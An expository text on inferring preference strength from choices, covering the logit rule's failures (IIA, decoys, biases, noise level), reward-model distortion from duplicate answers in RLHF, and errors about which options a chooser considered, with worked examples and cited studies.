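A weighted feature model adds a fixed amount for each extra unit of a feature, but under inverse planning the amount depends on the other options in the menu. When a person chooses X over one, two, three or four single candies, the inverse planning model's estimates are 4.61, 4.88, 5.05 and 5.16, so each further candy adds less than the one before. The students' mean ranks also rose by less each time, from 30.5 to 37.7, 40.6 and 42.3. Someone who had seen only the first two ranks might conclude that each forgone option adds 7.2 positions, which would put the choice over four candies at about 52, five places beyond the end of the ranking.

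Sometimes no set of weights will do. Consider a heuristic that adds up the number of chosen candies, the number of forgone candies and the number of forgone options, with weights $c$, $f$ and $o$. Two of the comparisons above place requirements on these weights:

- {X,A} over {B,C,D} should score higher than {X} over {A}. It has one more chosen candy, two more forgone candies and the same number of forgone options, so $c + 2f$ must be positive.
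- Lee's choice should score lower than Rachel's. It also has one more chosen candy, two more forgone candies and the same number of forgone options, so $c + 2f$ must be negative.

A heuristic with weights fitted to the model's answers on two-bag menus would meet the first requirement but get Newtson's conflict wrong. Adding the size of the largest rejected bag as a fourth feature solves the problem, because that bag grows by two candies in the first comparison and by only one in the second. But someone who saw only the two-bag menus couldn't have known that the heuristic needed to treat these cases differently.

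*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes an extreme version of learning from cases, a lookup table that stores the best prediction for each input. Given enough data, no other rule predicts those inputs much better. A table of the students' mean ranks would also be hard to beat on the 47 cards, but it would have no prediction for a 48th.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured how well fitted rules carry over to new groups of people in a related setting. They used two economic models and two flexible machine-learning methods to predict the sure amount of money that people would consider equivalent to a lottery ticket. The flexible methods were slightly better for most groups when the training and test data came from the same group, but less reliable when the data came from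 different groups. The researchers divided each method's error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve on the new group. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model, and 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible method.

The groups had also seen different lotteries, and this mattered more than the change of people. Among groups that had seen the same lotteries, all the methods carried over about equally well.

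The parallel with feature heuristics is loose, because a random forest is far more flexible than a sum of ten features, and the economists were predicting people's own valuations, not their judgments of someone else's. Still, it suggests that weights fitted to the students' rankings would probably work for other students sorting the same cards, or for new cards with a similar mix of bag sizes and shared candies. The weights would be less reliable for a menu of twenty lunches, or for one on which half the boxes come with something unpleasant. Anyone applying a weighted heuristic to menus like these would first have to collect judgments about them and refit the weights.

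## What happens when the assumed model of choosing is wrong?

Inverse planning depends on its model of how people choose. The version described so far assumes that people make random errors, that each option competes separately with every other, and that an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its attributes. If one of these assumptions is false, an observer can misjudge how strong a preference is, and can even end up further from the truth than before seeing any choices.

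### Mistaking reliability for strength

Suppose Alice orders eggplant over turkey ten times in a row, and an observer who assumes the logit rule initially considers utility gaps of 1 and 3 equally likely. Under that rule, Alice would order eggplant all ten times with probability 0.04 if the gap were 1 and 0.62 if it were 3, so the observer becomes 93 percent sure of the larger gap. But if Alice never errs, she would order eggplant all ten times with either gap, and the observer has mistaken her reliability for a strong preference.

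If the observer is instead certain that Alice never errs and that her tastes are fixed, a single turkey order among the ten has zero probability under every assignment of utilities without ties, so Bayes's rule gives no answer.

In the third experiment of their 2017 paper, Jern and colleagues tested which assumption ordinary people make. Thirty people recruited online each saw eight pairs of choices and judged which chooser liked candy X more. They answered on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant that the two choices were equally good evidence. The pairs differed in such things as how often someone had made the same choice and how many options or candies they had passed up. If choosers never erred, the two choices in every pair would be equally informative, but under the logit model one is stronger evidence than the other.

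On average, people favoured the same choice as the logit model in all eight pairs (p = 0.033 for one pair and p < 0.001 for the others, in one-tailed tests). So they treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence, which rules out the idea that they expected choosers to be perfect maximisers. But someone who simply counted choices and rejected options could have given similar answers, so the result doesn't show that participants had anything like the logit rule in mind. As in the earlier experiments, they may also have been judging certainty rather than strength.

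### What a perfect maximiser can reveal

People who never err can still reveal how strong their preferences are if they have to choose before knowing the facts. In 2021 Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analysed this case mathematically, using the example of a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treatment has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$ and no treatment has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. Treatment is better when

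$$c(1-q) < (1-c)q, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > c$$

The probability at which the doctor starts treating patients therefore equals $c$. If she treats only patients whose risk is above 20 percent, then $c = 0.2$, and she considers a missed heart attack $0.8/0.2 = 4$ times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The observer has learned the strength of her preference even though she made no random errors.

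This approach, called inverse decision theory, works only if the observer sees enough borderline cases. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 74 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. If every patient arrives with a conclusive test, no number of decisions is enough, because doctors with very different values of $c$ would all make the same choices.

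The doctor may also ignore some of the information she has. If the observer knows that she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, essentially the same formula applies. If the observer doesn't know what she ignores, the number of decisions needed can grow with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$, and the proof requires an extra technical condition.

These theorems assume that the observer knows each patient's risk and that the doctor weighs costs by the true probabilities. Suppose she starts treating at a true risk of 0.2 but perceives that risk as 0.3. Her actual $c$ is 0.3, so she considers a missed heart attack only about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who didn't know about the misperception would conclude that she considers it four times as bad.

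### The red bus and the blue bus

Under the logit rule, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their utilities, so adding a third option doesn't change them. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The standard counterexample is a commuter who can drive or take a red bus and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If the commuter doesn't care about colour, he will still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of driving rather than taking the red bus therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The logit rule keeps them at 1:1 and predicts that he will choose each of the three options a third of the time.

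Jern and colleagues acknowledge that if the commuter drives, their model would mistakenly infer a stronger preference for driving when there are two buses than when there is one. Suppose driving is worth 1 or 2 to him, with equal probability, and taking the bus is also worth 1 or 2, with equal probability, whatever the bus's colour. With one bus, seeing him drive raises the probability that driving is worth 2 from 0.5 to 0.616.

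With two buses, the logit rule says that he drives with probability 0.4547 if driving is worth 2 and 0.2444 if it is worth 1, averaging over the two possible values of the bus. The observer's probability that driving is worth 2 is then

$$\frac{0.4547}{0.4547 + 0.2444} = 0.650$$

With ten identical buses it would be 0.707, so a company could make its customers appear to have a strong preference for driving by painting its buses different colours.

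An extra forgone option is evidence when it offers something new, because it gives the person another chance to find something better. A commuter who dislikes buses might be tempted by a tram, but not by a blue bus. A heuristic that counts forgone options makes the same mistake as the logit rule. One that counts unique attributes, as Newtson's principles do, avoids this mistake as long as the observer knows not to count colour.

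### Repairing the rule

The nested logit model puts similar options in a group, or nest. The group then competes with the car under the ordinary logit rule, as if it were a single option with utility

$$V = \lambda \ln \sum_k \exp(U_k/\lambda)$$

The sum runs over the options in the group. The parameter $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and is lower when the options resemble one another more closely. For two buses that are each worth $U$, this gives $V = U + \lambda \ln 2$. When $\lambda = 1$, the model is the ordinary logit rule, and the observer's probability that driving is worth 2 is 0.650. It falls to 0.633 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.619 when $\lambda = 0.1$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the second bus no longer affects the inference and the probability returns to 0.616.

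Jern and colleagues suggest another solution, a probit model with correlated random terms. Rain, for example, makes both buses more attractive than the observer would expect, so their random terms rise together. If the terms are perfectly correlated, the commuter never finds the blue bus attractive on a day when the red one isn't. A probit model with independent terms doesn't solve the problem.

In both models, somebody has to decide which options belong together. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a rule that measures similarity instead. They wanted to predict people's movements for robots, where the options are paths through space and nearly every path has close neighbours. For a list of separate options, their rule is

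$$P(i) \propto \frac{\exp(U_i)}{\sum_k s(i,k)}$$

Here $s(i,k)$ measures how similar options $i$ and $k$ are, and can be scaled to run from 1 for identical options to 0 for completely different ones. The sum includes the option itself and comes to 1 for the car and 2 for each bus. Each bus therefore gets half its usual weight, so the two together count as one, and the observer's probability is 0.616 again.

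Bobu and colleagues tested the similarity rule on 80 people online, excluding three who failed an attention check. Each person chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group could go left or right by equally long paths, and 47.5 percent went left. The other group had two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. The logit rule predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, and the similarity rule predicted no change. The actual figure was 41 percent, which was significantly higher than the logit rule's prediction and not significantly different from the similarity rule's.

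This is good evidence against the plain logit rule, but weaker evidence for the similarity rule. The second group had only 37 people, so the margin of error on the 41 percent is about 16 points either way. The similarity rule also needs a list of the features that make options similar, and a wrong list can bring the problem back. For example, the two buses are quite different to a commuter whose friends all ride the blue one.

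### Duplicate answers in language model training

Many answers from a language model express the same idea in different words. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can distort a reward model's scores. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one idea and 40 percent another, and each person is asked to pick the best of three answers. Two of the answers express the popular idea, so its supporters split their votes, and the three answers get 30, 30 and 40 percent. A reward model fitted with the logit rule scores the unpopular answer higher than each popular one by $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29$. If people had compared one answer of each kind, the popular one would have scored higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

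They also demonstrated this with a small reward model built on PaLM 2, a Google language model. The only question was whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 usually gave short answers, and its successor GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, and was instructed to prefer a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one otherwise. It picked an answer from GPT-4 about 70 percent of the time, regardless of how many answers it saw.

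The reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases when it was trained on pairs with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. Its accuracy fell below 50 percent when it was trained on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. In those sets, the GPT-4 answers split 70 percent of the votes, about 23 percent each, so the GPT-3.5 answer received the most votes of any single answer, with 30 percent.

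The experiment used a single question, simulated judges and deliberately lopsided sets of answers. Xu and colleagues say that the problem is not pronounced in the usual procedure, which fits a reward model to pairs. The models they used are old, but the error comes from splitting the votes, so a more capable reward model fitted to the same sets in the same way would learn the same wrong ranking.

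Paired comparisons don't protect methods that have no separate reward model and instead use the language model's own probability of producing an answer to score that answer. Suppose there are 10 ways to express the popular idea and $n$ ways to express the unpopular one, all equally good. If 60 percent of people prefer the popular idea in paired comparisons, the trained model will express it with probability $15/(15+n)$, which is 0.60 when $n = 10$ but only 0.13 when $n = 100$. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour ideas that take longer to explain, because there are more ways to word a long answer.

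### Complements and decoys

Additive utilities fail when attributes are worth more together than apart. A Blu-ray player is of little use without a disc, for instance. Jern and colleagues point out that when A and B complement each other, choosing an option with X, A and B is weaker evidence of liking X.

Suppose A and B are worth 1 each, X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and a person gives up something worth 5 to get all three. If utilities add up, this choice raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 0.5 to 0.69. If having A and B together adds another 2, the probability rises only to 0.59, because the pair already explains much of the choice. Other combinations, such as ice cream and tomatoes, are worth less together than separately.

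An observer can add a term to the model for each pair of attributes that interact. But ten attributes form 45 pairs, and a handful of choices isn't enough to estimate 45 interactions, so the observer has to rely on prior knowledge for most of them. There is some evidence that people use such knowledge. Jern and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Bergen and colleagues in which people took some non-additive utilities into account when inferring preferences.

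Context effects are harder to repair. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option, but not clearly worse than another, makes people more likely to choose the first option. Suppose Alice chooses equally often between an eggplant lunch and a turkey lunch. The deli then adds a smaller eggplant lunch at the same price. She never orders it, but she now orders the large eggplant lunch 60 percent of the time and turkey 40 percent. An observer using the logit rule would infer that the utility gap between the two original lunches had grown from 0 to $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, although her tastes had not changed.

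Neither nested logit nor correlated probit can explain this. Both are random utility models in which an option's utility doesn't depend on the menu, so a new option can take choices from the others but never make one of them more popular. The similarity rule of Bobu and colleagues does even worse. Suppose the decoy is worth 2 less than the large eggplant lunch, has a similarity of 0.5 to it and is completely unlike the turkey. The rule then predicts that adding the decoy will reduce the large eggplant lunch from 50 to 38 percent of orders.

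To account for decoys, the observer needs a model in which an option's value depends on the other options available. The same option can then have different values, and the observer must decide which one is the person's real preference.

### Choosers with systematic biases

The logit rule treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes random error would predict the smoking well but infer that the person values smoking.

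Their own model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Suppose a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Then $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so a person would choose $100 today. But they would choose $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, over $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Someone who discounts this way may set out for a vegetarian café, pass a donut shop and give in. If they foresee the temptation, they may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The model covers both kinds of people, and people who don't discount at all, and infers their preferences, beliefs and biases together from the route they take.

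Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with people's in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people already had evidence that the walker liked the café and knew that he had accurate information. They gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- In the second, 71 people explained a single route in their own words, without that background. The model and the participants agreed on the three likeliest types of explanation. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation.
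- In the third, 50 people saw a walker end up at the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants agreed.

The third result is interesting because a count of visits favours donuts two to one, but the result is close to an even split. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points, but a 95 percent margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14, so the safest conclusion is that many people don't simply count. The experiments compare the model only with human guesses, so they can't show whether either was right about what a real walker wanted.

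In a simulation, the researcher knows the true preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated choosers with biases including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. In the first set of tests, the choosers moved around small random environments, and an observer used Bayes's rule to infer which of 64 possible reward functions each one had.

When the observer knew the type and degree of bias, a biased chooser could reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one. With enough data, this was true for at least some settings of every bias tested except one based on prospect theory. A driving simulation shows why. Drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their preferences, so an observer choosing among four possible sets of preferences did no better than guessing. Among short-sighted drivers,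 those who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while the rest merged. Watching short-sighted drivers typically raised the probability the observer gave to the true preferences from 0.25 to about 0.50.

When the observer wrongly assumed the logit rule, its inferences were often very poor, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted chooser heads for a nearby reward because it can't see far enough to notice a bigger, more distant one. The observer assumes the chooser has considered both, and concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to the chooser than the nearby one.

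An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree often still did better than one who assumed the logit rule. So did an observer who modelled short-sightedness in the wrong way. But Chan and colleagues simulated only choosers with one bias each, and real people combine several in unknown proportions.

### Fitting the noise level

A simpler remedy is to keep the logit rule and adjust $\beta$, which measures how reliably someone takes the better option. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, estimated $\beta$ by giving the chooser known goals and seeing how often the chooser made mistakes. They then used that estimate to infer unknown goals in simulated grid worlds, and compared the results with those from the common default of $\beta = 1$.

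Fitting $\beta$ helped most when choosers were more erratic than the default implies. Setting $\beta$ too high did much more damage than setting it too low, because the observer then treats each mistake as strong evidence about preferences. Suppose someone picks an option that is worth 1 less to them than the alternative. Under their true preferences, that choice has a probability of 0.27 if $\beta = 1$, but only 0.007 if $\beta = 5$, so an observer who assumes the higher value will nearly rule out the true preferences after one mistake.

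A fitted $\beta$ also helped with some systematic biases. It improved inferences about short-sighted choosers and those who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not about optimists. Even where it helped, the inferences were often much worse than those of an observer who knew the true bias. Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who steered with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of paths. The fitted value improved inferences from the steering but made no difference for the comparisons, which people had answered almost perfectly.

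They recommend guessing low when $\beta$ is unknown. That is sensible for a robot that has to act on its conclusions, which is the case they measured, but risky for someone measuring preference strength. Because choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap, an observer with plenty of data who sets $\beta$ too low will rank the options correctly but overstate every gap between them.

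### Can a wrong model do worse than a crude heuristic?

Simulations by Chan and colleagues show that inference with a wrong model of the chooser can be worse than no inference at all. This partly supports an argument that a heuristic is safer than inverse planning, because it makes fewer assumptions about the chooser and its conclusions never come with 98 percent confidence. But the simulations compared the wrong model with the prior, not with a heuristic, and a heuristic can also be wrong because of its assumptions about the chooser.

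Suppose Bob values the café 1 more than the donut shop, but temptation adds 2 to the pull of donuts whenever he passes the shop. Over ten days he buys donuts seven times and goes to the café three times. An observer who ignores temptation considers two possibilities: the café is worth 1 more to Bob, or the donut shop is. Under the logit rule, Bob's choices are $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely if he prefers donuts. The probability the observer gives to the truth, that Bob prefers the café, falls from 0.50 to 0.02, and more days like these would lower it further. A heuristic that counts visits also ranks donuts higher, but it doesn't produce a probability.

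A heuristic does better when the features it counts happen not to depend on the model's false assumption. In the Oppenheimer experiment, anyone who added up the votes for each source would have seen that GPT-4 won, 70 to 30. But someone who compared average votes per answer would have made the same mistake as the reward model. An observer has to know that the GPT-4 answers are near-duplicates to choose the right count, and an observer who knows that can also correct the model.

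The better reply to the critic is to consider more than one model, as Evans and colleagues do. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that donuts tempt Bob in this way or don't tempt him at all. After the same ten days, the observer assigns a probability of 0.50 to Bob preferring the café. The observer has learned almost nothing about his preference, but has avoided becoming confident in the wrong answer. With more models, more explanations fit the same choices, so the observer needs other evidence to tell them apart. If Bob starts taking a longer route that avoids the donut shop, temptation becomes a much better explanation than a love of donuts.

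## What happens when the observer is wrong about which options were considered?

Inverse planning treats every unchosen option in the assumed choice set as one the person considered and rejected. If the person never noticed one of those options, the observer mistakenly assumes they rejected it and infers a preference to explain why. This can happen even if the observer knows exactly how noisy or biased the person's choices are, because the observer is still wrong about which options the person considered.

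Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The store sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet, so she buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

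Suppose the packaging is worth either 0 or 3 to her, with equal probability, and the cheap packet is otherwise worth 2 more than the flashy one. Under the logit rule, a shopper who saw both would buy the flashy packet with probability 0.12 if the packaging were worth 0 to her and 0.73 if it were worth 3. After one purchase of the flashy packet, an observer who assumes she saw both will be 86 percent sure that she likes the packaging, and after three, more than 99 percent sure. But if she wants peanuts and sees only the flashy packet, she will buy it whatever she thinks of the packaging, so the observer should stay at 50 percent no matter how many times she buys it.

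### Choices from a set nobody listed

The same problem can arise with many kinds of behaviour that don't look like choices from a menu. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating most of the feedback that people give robots as a choice that roughly maximises reward. The robot needs the set of options and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour that has a reward. It then applies the logit rule to those rewards.

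Suppose a person can either switch a robot off, which leaves it where it is for the remaining time, or do nothing, which lets it finish what it had started. If they switch it off, the robot can conclude that, of these two options, they probably prefer that it stay where it is.

The first two columns of this table follow Jeon and colleagues, and the third gives examples of how the assumed set could be wrong.

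| Feedback | Options the robot assumes | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two paths | The two paths shown | The person looked at only one |
| Demonstrating a task | Every path the robot could take | The person can't steer well enough to show the best one |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | Some pushes are out of reach |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The person who did nothing wasn't watching |
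| Giving an instruction | Every instruction in the robot's repertoire | The person doesn't know some of them |

In a comparison the options are explicit, while in the other cases they are at least partly implicit. Jeon and colleagues point out that an implicit set lets a person choose among far more options than anyone could display, but that the robot may get the set wrong and so draw worse conclusions.

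### Five kinds of error

If a person chooses something that the robot thought was impossible, the robot can tell that its assumed set is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues classify the errors that the robot can't detect this way, labelling each with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option across the real and assumed sets was available to the person, and B if it existed only in the assumed set. The number is 1 if the assumed set is too small, 2 if it is too large, and 3 if it is missing some real options and includes some false ones. There is no B1, because a set that is too small contains only options the person really had.

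Alice's walk to lunch can illustrate all five. She dislikes walking, knows of a 10-minute route and a 12-minute route, and takes the shorter one. The observer initially thinks it equally likely that each minute of walking lowers her utility by 1 unit or, because she enjoys walking, raises it by 1.

| Routes the observer assumes (minutes) | Error | Probability that Alice enjoys walking |
|---|---|---|
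| 10 and 12 | None | 0.12 |
| 10 | A1 | 0.50 |
| 10, 12 and 15 | A2 | 0.01 |
| 10 and 15 | A3 | 0.01 |
| 9, 10 and 12 | B2 | 0.31 |
| 9 and 10 | B3 | 0.73 |

If the observer's list of options includes a 15-minute route that Alice has never heard of, the observer gets closer to the truth, because she would have rejected that route anyway. Adding a 9-minute shortcut she doesn't know about can mislead the observer, because she would probably have taken it if she had known. If the observer adds only the shortcut and leaves out the 12-minute route, the route she took is the longest on the list, and the observer concludes that she enjoys walking.

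### What the errors do in simulation

Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid. The robot starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and some squares contain lava. Reward depends on reaching the goal, contact with lava and time taken. The robot is given the weight for reaching the goal but has to infer the other two weights from a demonstration.

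For each class, the researchers randomly drew six pairs of choice sets per world from a pool of paths that were each ideal under at least one possible reward function. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set. The robot then made two inferences, one using the person's real set and one using the wrong set. The researchers compared the entropy, or uncertainty, of the two resulting beliefs. They also measured regret, which is how much reward the robot lost by acting on the belief from the wrong set. Regret is negative if the wrong set leads to better behaviour.

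| Error | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Underconfident | 0.23 |
| B3 | No clear direction | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret. The worst of its 24 trials had a regret of 24.7, half the total for the class.

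B3 is the only class in which the demonstration can be the worst path in the robot's assumed set. In B2, the robot's set includes everything the person considered, so it contains something worse than the demonstration as long as the person had a second option. In A3, the demonstration is the best path in either set. In one B3 example, the person chose between two poor paths and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained only shorter paths with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long path with a lot of lava, the opposite of the truth. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on wrong models of behaviour in general, cites this work as showing that errors in the choice set can be catastrophic.

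A fifth gridworld used a more realistic error. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot treated the goal as one source of reward among several, and assumed the person had also considered a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. That extra path made the robot less certain than it should have been (an entropy change of −0.614) and led to a regret of 0.666, almost three times the B2 average.

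### When the errors cancel out

The A1 and A2 results are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose a person would make the same choice $c$ from either of two sets, $X$ and $Y$. Let $R(X,c)$ be the reward the robot earns if it interprets the choice using $X$. If $X$ is the real set and the robot assumes $Y$, the regret is

$$R(X,c) - R(Y,c)$$

If $Y$ is the real set and the robot assumes $X$, the regret is the same number with the opposite sign. When both cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

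The theorem needs both conditions. The peanut example fails the first because a shopper who saw both packets might well have bought the cheap one. The second is also doubtful in practice, because an observer who can see the whole shelf is more likely to include packets the shopper missed than to omit packets she saw.

### Too large or too small?

When an observer is unsure which options were considered, Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest assuming a large set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Making B3 less likely matters more, because the average gain from A2 was only 0.04 (standard deviation 0.49 over 24 trials), too small to distinguish from no effect.

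Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant*. They consider someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The controls are so difficult that even the person's best attempt spills most of the cup. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated any movement infers that they wanted to spill coffee. The researchers prove that, if the person always demonstrates their best available movement, a robot that assumes too large a set of possible movements can become certain of the wrong reward. A robot that assumes too small a set at worst learns nothing, as in the A1 row for Alice.

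The two papers also disagree about how assuming too large a set affects confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey find, in both their proof and their simulations, that it makes a robot overconfident, while Freedman and colleagues found underconfidence. Under the logit rule, either can happen. Adding a 15-minute route to Alice's list lowers the probability that she enjoys walking from 0.12 to 0.01, but adding a 10.5-minute route instead raises it to 0.15. Someone who dislikes walking would often choose a route only half a minute longer, so rejecting it counts slightly against the explanation that Alice dislikes walking. If the chooser never errs, rejecting an option can only rule explanations out.

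The practical advice is easier to reconcile, because in both papers the danger is that the robot's set contains better options than the person had. Jonnavittula and Losey avoid this by comparing a demonstration only with alternatives that the person could easily have produced, such as the same motion with small slips or fewer joystick commands. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. The weakness of this approach is that the robot could mistake someone who tilts the cup on purpose for someone who tried and failed to hold it level.

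They tested the method on ten students, who taught a robot arm three tasks that the researchers had made hard to demonstrate. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed the students could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred the result. The study was small, and its tasks were designed so that people's demonstrations would fall short of what they wanted, which is the situation the method is built for.

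### Modelling what the person considered

Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options that someone actually weighs. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) describes consideration as a step between the menu and the choice that exists because attention takes effort. The idea comes from marketing and psychology, and *Consider or Choose?* (2023) reports abundant evidence that shoppers first narrow down the products and then choose from the rest.

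In a simple model of this kind, the observer of the peanut purchase starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the shopper never noticed the cheap packet. After she buys the flashy packet once, the probability that she likes the packaging rises only to 0.61, rather than 0.86, and the probability that she missed the cheap packet rises to 0.70. If she buys the flashy packet ten times in a row, and either always or never notices the cheap one, the observer becomes 98 percent sure that she never notices it. The probability that she likes the packaging falls back to 0.51, because even a shopper who liked it would probably have bought the cheap packet at least once in ten visits if she had seen it.

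It is hard to know how likely people are to overlook an option. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) reviews several sources of evidence. Some researchers use surveys of which brands shoppers have heard of, or periodic records of what vending machines had in stock. Others look for something that affects which options people consider but not what they prefer. One study of computer sales assumes that advertising determines which computers people know about but not how much they like them.

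Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that each person considered some minimum number of options. If there are five options and someone considered at least three, they preferred their choice to at least two others, so it must be among their top three. This rules out some possible preferences but doesn't identify the exact ones.

Applying the method to car insurance suggests that estimates of preference strength can be distorted when people don't consider every option. Earlier studies of risky choices had often found implausibly strong risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues show that low risk aversion can explain which deductibles households chose if some households didn't consider every deductible. In their model, more than three in four households must have considered only some of the deductibles. The researchers did not observe which deductibles any household considered, so the result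 depends on the rest of the model being right.

Contradictory choices can reveal how a person narrows down their options. Bhardwaj and Manocha (2021), in *Choice by Rejection*, describe a hiring committee that prefers candidate x to candidate y. When z also applies, the committee picks y, and when w applies as well, it picks x again. The committee first rejects whoever has the weakest publications among candidates in comparable fields, then picks the best of the rest. When z applies, x has the weakest record, so the committee rejects x before the final comparison with y. When w also applies, the committee rejects w instead of x. An observer who ignored the first stage might think the committee kept changing its mind about x and y.

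Without such reversals, choices alone may not show whether someone overlooked an option or disliked it. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove that if people's consideration sets stay fixed when prices change, any demand pattern involving overlooked products could also come from people who considered every product but valued those ones less than the rest. For example, never noticing the cheap packet and strongly disliking it can produce the same purchases at every price.

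Bhattacharya and Martin show that for some purposes the observer doesn't need to know which options people considered. An economist can calculate how much a tax on school fees would cost parents without knowing which schools each family considered, provided the tax doesn't change what they consider. But it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to point out the cheap packet to the shopper. A large enough subsidy could help distinguish people who don't want a product from people who never considered it. If nearly everyone who noticed the product would take it at the subsidised price, the share of people who still don't take it is roughly the share who never considered it.

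### Asking and showing

It is usually easier to ask people which options they considered. In the peanut example, the observer could ask "Did you see the cheap packet?" and use the answer to decide whether to believe 0.86 or 0.50. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for choices that seem odd given the options it assumes the person considered, and then check those options with the person. Waiting for people to reveal their options through their choices takes much longer. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that someone who can either tilt a cup or turn it over, and is fairly reliable ($\beta = 5$), has at most a 29 percent chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

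People can also overlook a feature of an option they did see. A shopper might look at both packets without checking the price. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) represents this by giving each feature its own noise level, which is higher for features the person paid little attention to. A demonstration then provides little evidence about how much the person cares about such a feature, and the robot can ask about it directly.

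Showing a person the options removes most of the guesswork about which ones they considered. If someone puts both packets in front of the shopper and she takes the cheap one, the probability that she likes the packaging falls from 0.50 to 0.23. But only a few options can be shown at once. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative feedback when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine-tuning.

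### Do people allow for what others can't see?

Infants' inferences, like those of the toddlers described earlier, seem to depend on which options were available. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, a paper on 13-month-olds, describes earlier studies in which infants watched an agent repeatedly approach one object. The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the agent later approached a different object instead of the usual one, but only if a second object had been present from the start.

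A harder test is whether observers discount an option that was present but hidden from the chooser. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *POPKI*, showed people animations of an agent choosing between two objects. The agent could see both objects from the start in some animations, while in others a barrier hid one until the final choice. Their inverse planning model jointly infers what the agent could see, what it knew and what it prefers. If one object was hidden, the model predicts less surprise when the agent switches to it, because the earlier choices were weak evidence of a preference. Chen and colleagues report that the model's predictions closely match people's ratings of surprise.

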